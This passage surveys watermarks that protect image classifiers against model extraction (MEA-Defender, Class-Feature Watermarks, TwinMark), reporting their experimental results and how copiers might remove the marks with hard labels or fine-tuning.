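The owner also trains the model to label other mixtures of cars and airplanes as either a car or an airplane. Otherwise, a thief who experimented with mixed pictures might notice the watermark. This step reduced the share of other mixtures that copies labelled as birds from 48% to 5%.

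Unlike most designers of such watermarks, Lv and colleagues also varied the source of the copier's images. They copied a CIFAR-10 model using the *Knockoff Nets* attack, which trains the copy on full probabilities. The original model was 81.8% accurate, and the decision threshold was 30%.

| Images the copier used | Copy's accuracy | Watermark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.7% | 97.9% |
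| Tiny-ImageNet | 76.3% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.9% | 95.9% |
| Caltech-256 | 22.5% | 65.4% |

Using other people's pictures made the copy less accurate but did little to remove the watermark. Even the nearly useless copy trained on Caltech-256 was well above the threshold. Lv and colleagues call all three outside collections completely out-of-distribution, which is too strong for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, since both contain many animals and vehicles.

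The watermark doesn't survive if the copier trains on hard labels. Lv and colleagues explain that the watermark works by shifting the boundaries between classes, and that probabilities contain more information about those boundaries than the predicted class does. They defend their assumption that the copier uses soft labels by arguing that copies trained on hard labels are generally less accurate.

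Their account of why the watermark survives extraction is incomplete. They show that the marked model's representations of the composites lie among its representations of birds, and infer that the same will be true of a copy that learns to recognise birds. But the copy starts from different weights and isn't trained on any composites, so it could learn to recognise birds with quite different features. The watermark's failure with hard labels suggests that the probabilities on ordinary cars, airplanes and birds carry the necessary information, but the experiments don't show how.

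Lv and colleagues report that copies matched 71.1% of triggers with their watermark, MEA-Defender, compared with 18.7% with the entangled watermark. The 18.7% is identical to the average that Jia and colleagues published after subtracting false matches, so the comparison slightly favours MEA-Defender. A later comparison gave a very different figure for entangled watermarks.

### Class-Feature Watermarks and a measure of entanglement

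*Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested both watermarks by copying marked models on CIFAR-10. The copies kept 99.3% to 99.7% of the entangled watermark, about five times the published figure, and just over 99% of the MEA-Defender watermark. An unmarked model gave the secret label to 17.5% of the entangled triggers and 1.0% of the MEA-Defender triggers.

Differences in set-up presumably explain the gap. In these tests, entangled triggers made up 5% of the training data, and the owner's model matched 99.9% of them. In the 2020 experiments it had matched only about a quarter, so the copy had much less of the watermark to learn. The MEA-Defender model was 7.6 points less accurate than an unmarked one, which is a large loss for a watermark.

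Xiao and colleagues also propose a way to measure entanglement. For each layer $l$, they take the network's average output $\bar a_l$ over the triggers and $\bar b_l$ over ordinary images, and calculate

$$\text{RE}=\min_l\left|\frac{\bar a_l\cdot\bar b_l}{\|\bar a_l\|\,\|\bar b_l\|}\right|.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two averages. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Xiao and colleagues use the lowest value among a network's layers as its entanglement, because they expect the least entangled layer to limit what a copy can learn. A network with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in three layers therefore has an entanglement of 0.1.

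They prove a version of this for a model with a single linear layer. The copy's answer to any input is then a weighted sum of the answers the copier received. If the secret answer is at right angles to all of those answers, no weighted sum of them can equal it.

For deep networks, the evidence is experimental. With triggers made by altering ordinary images, watermark accuracy in the copy dropped sharply once entanglement fell below about 0.3. But other watermarks in the same study had entanglements of only 0.04 and 0.19, and the copies still matched 69% and 57% of the triggers. Entanglement is useful for comparing similar triggers, but a low value doesn't guarantee that the copy will lose the watermark.

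The type of trigger alone doesn't determine whether a watermark passes into the copy either. A picture blended over the whole image worked on about 0.1% of test images in Lee and colleagues' ImageNet student models, but on 39% to 43% in Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 copies. It didn't transfer at all on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images than CIFAR-10. Results from CIFAR-10's 32-by-32-pixel images may therefore overstate how well such a watermark would survive copying in a commercial classifier.

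In a Class-Feature Watermark, the triggers are unaltered images from several classes outside the task, all given the same label. For CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues used 150 photographs from ten unrelated CIFAR-100 classes. They trained the model on the task and the triggers together. They then fine-tuned it to increase the entanglement and keep its responses to the triggers close to one another, so that copying would be less likely to scatter those responses.

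The copier in the tests had 5% of the task's training data and a pool of outside data, which for the image tasks came from ImageNet. None of the outside data came from the classes that supplied the triggers. The tests used two extraction methods to select which items to send to the watermarked model, up to 25,000 for CIFAR-10. After training the copy, the copier tried to remove the watermark from it, using the same 5% of the task data. Earlier schemes, including entangled watermarks and MEA-Defender, failed this combined test of extraction and removal.

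Xiao and colleagues noticed that removal tends to move triggers from the secret label to one particular other label, so they score their own watermark by adding the shares of triggers that receive either label. This is more generous than the usual scoring. The ranges in the table cover the two extraction methods, and the last column counts only the secret label.

| Task | Unmarked model, either label | Copy, either label | After removal, either label | After removal, secret label |
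|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.0% | 88.0–94.0% | 74.7–79.3% | 65.6% |
| CIFAR-20 | 6.7% | 81.3–85.3% | 64.7–70.7% | 56.0% |
| Imagenette | 11.4% | 83.3–86.7% | 73.3–76.7% | 61.3% |
| DBPedia (text) | 15.4% | 94.3–97.3% | 80.6–88.7% | 73.5% |
| Spoken words | 8.7% | 94.0–95.0% | 79.4–82.1% | 70.1% |

The paper gives 70.15% as the lowest score after extraction and removal, but its results include 64.67% for CIFAR-20. That lower score is still almost ten times that of an unmarked model, and most of the watermark remains even when only the secret label is counted. The watermark reduced the accuracy of the owner's model by at most 0.4 points, except on Imagenette, where the drop was 2.7 points.

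An owner who counts either label has to predict the second one before seeing the suspect's answers, because picking it afterwards would make chance matches more common than the table suggests. Xiao and colleagues can often predict it from how the model represents its classes, but they advise choosing a secret label with only one likely alternative.

### TwinMark: a message in the scores and features

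TwinMark, the method introduced in *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (Karim, Feigl and colleagues, 2026), hides a secret 64-bit message in the model's ordinary outputs instead of using trigger pictures. A service may return class scores or features, the numbers that a late layer computes for each image. TwinMark writes the message into both, because a student that imitates one may learn nothing about the other.

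The service adds a small secret pattern to the scores, and the pattern depends on the predicted class. Suppose a model gives pictures of ships an average score of 3 for ship and 0.5 each for airplane and cat. To write a 1, the service adds 0.1 to the airplane score and subtracts 0.1 from the cat score. To write a 0, it does the reverse.

| Message bit | Ship | Airplane | Cat | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
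| 1 | 85.8% | 7.8% | 6.4% | Ship |
| 0 | 85.8% | 6.4% | 7.8% | Ship |

A student that imitates the probabilities learns which of the two wrong answers should be slightly more likely. The owner can later average the student's scores over many ship images and read the bit. The hard label is the same for either value of the bit, so a student trained on hard labels learns nothing about the bit.

The real pattern is longer and mixes all 64 bits. The secret key also flips a different selection of bits for each class, so averages from many classes give separate readings of the same message. Training penalizes variation in the model's own scores along the directions that carry the message.

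For the features, the owner scales each image's list of numbers to length one, giving a vector $u$. The key supplies a set of directions $v_j$ and signs $d_j=\pm1$ for each bit. The owner reads the bit from the sign of

$$s=\frac1L\sum_{\text{images}}\sum_j d_j\,(v_j\cdot u)^2,$$

where the average runs over $L$ fixed, ordinary images. Training pushes $s$ above zero for a 1 and below zero for a 0. A student that closely imitates the features will have similar averages.

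Karim and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with ten teachers, each with its own key. They distilled each teacher into two students, one that imitated its probabilities and one that imitated its features. An unrelated model should get about half the bits wrong.

| Student imitates | Errors in the score message | Errors in the feature message | Students detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 11.1% | 49.8% | 10 of 10 |
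| Features | 49.5% | 3.4% | 10 of 10 |

An error rate of 11.1% means about seven wrong bits out of 64. An unrelated model would do that well far less often than once in a thousand tries, the limit Karim and colleagues set for false accusations.

The message reached only the output that the student had imitated, even though these students started from the same initial weights as their teachers. In language models, distillation between networks with shared initial weights can pass on traits that the imitated outputs don't visibly express, but that didn't happen here. Students with four other architectures, which couldn't share those weights, inherited the message almost as reliably. The owner detected it in 19 of the 20 that had imitated probabilities and in all 20 that had imitated features.

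TwinMark lowered the teachers' accuracy from 62.6% to 61.4%, and that of students that imitated probabilities by 0.4 points. Students that imitated features lost no accuracy, but their features became less useful for other purposes. When Karim and colleagues classified images by finding the most similar features, accuracy dropped by 4.4 points.

The method did less well on CIFAR-10. With a 32-bit message, the five students that imitated probabilities got 31% of the bits wrong, and the owner detected none of them. A classifier with ten classes has few wrong answers to hide a message in, though Karim and colleagues say that this alone doesn't explain the failure.

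TwinMark's threat model excludes hard labels and services that return only the few most likely classes. This limits the owner's check as well as the copying. The owner needs the suspect's full scores or probabilities to read the score message, and needs its features to read the feature message. The owner could not read either message from a pirate service that returns only the predicted class, though the owner of a trigger-set watermark can check such a service.

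Text watermarks pass more easily into a student model. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half anew at each step, and the language model chooses words from the favoured half slightly more often than it otherwise would. Every passage it writes contains some of this bias, so a student language model trained on enough of its text tends to acquire the bias too. If 56% of the student's words came from the favoured half, a sample of 1,000 words would contain 560 of them, almost four standard deviations above the 500 expected by chance. A trigger-set watermark adds no comparable bias to a classifier's answers to ordinary images, and a single hard label has little room for a hidden signal.

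### Self-labelled public images against these watermarks

A thief who can only query the model and trains a new network on its full output probabilities can't rely on public images to remove these watermarks. The MEA-Defender results are the most direct evidence. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, entangled watermarks and Class-Feature Watermarks also survived copying with a pool of images drawn partly from ImageNet. The evidence for TwinMark is narrower because its copiers used the owner's training images. TwinMark's message depends on how the model responds to ordinary images from its task, and photographs of other things may bring out less of that response.

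Hard labels help the thief much more, because they remove MEA-Defender's watermark and probably most of TwinMark's score message. REFIT already uses them, partly because Chen and colleagues found that copies trained on the model's scores tended to match more triggers. Hard labels also greatly reduce the accuracy of a copy trained from scratch on a task with many classes, so a watermark that survives only in soft labels still gives the owner some protection. A thief who starts from the stolen weights seems to lose little accuracy by using hard labels, at least with ten classes and some correctly labelled images.

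The stolen weights already contain the watermark, so the thief has to remove it as well as avoid relearning it. With an older watermark, the self-labelled images usually contain nothing that would restore the secret labels. If a watermark shares its features with the task, the same images may help to preserve it, because training that preserves those features also preserves the response to the triggers. If the stolen model gives some of the public images the secret label, the thief will be training the copy on the watermark itself.

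Several of these studies did modify the owner's weights. MEA-Defender's watermark accuracy stayed above 70% after 100 rounds of fine-tuning. Class-Feature Watermarks scored at least 96% on CIFAR-10 after each of ten removal methods, counting either label. TwinMark's feature message remained readable in all ten teachers after ten rounds of fine-tuning. The tests on stolen weights didn't cover its score message, because the service adds that message only when it answers a query.

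These results are encouraging for owners, but they don't show how well the watermarks would withstand REFIT. Chen and colleagues showed that fine-tuning results depend heavily on the learning rate. The removal methods in the Class-Feature tests used a small set of task images, without any public images labelled by the watermarked model. With those images, a thief could use a higher learning rate and repair the damage it does to the model, but the images might also preserve the watermark. None of these studies measured which effect is larger.
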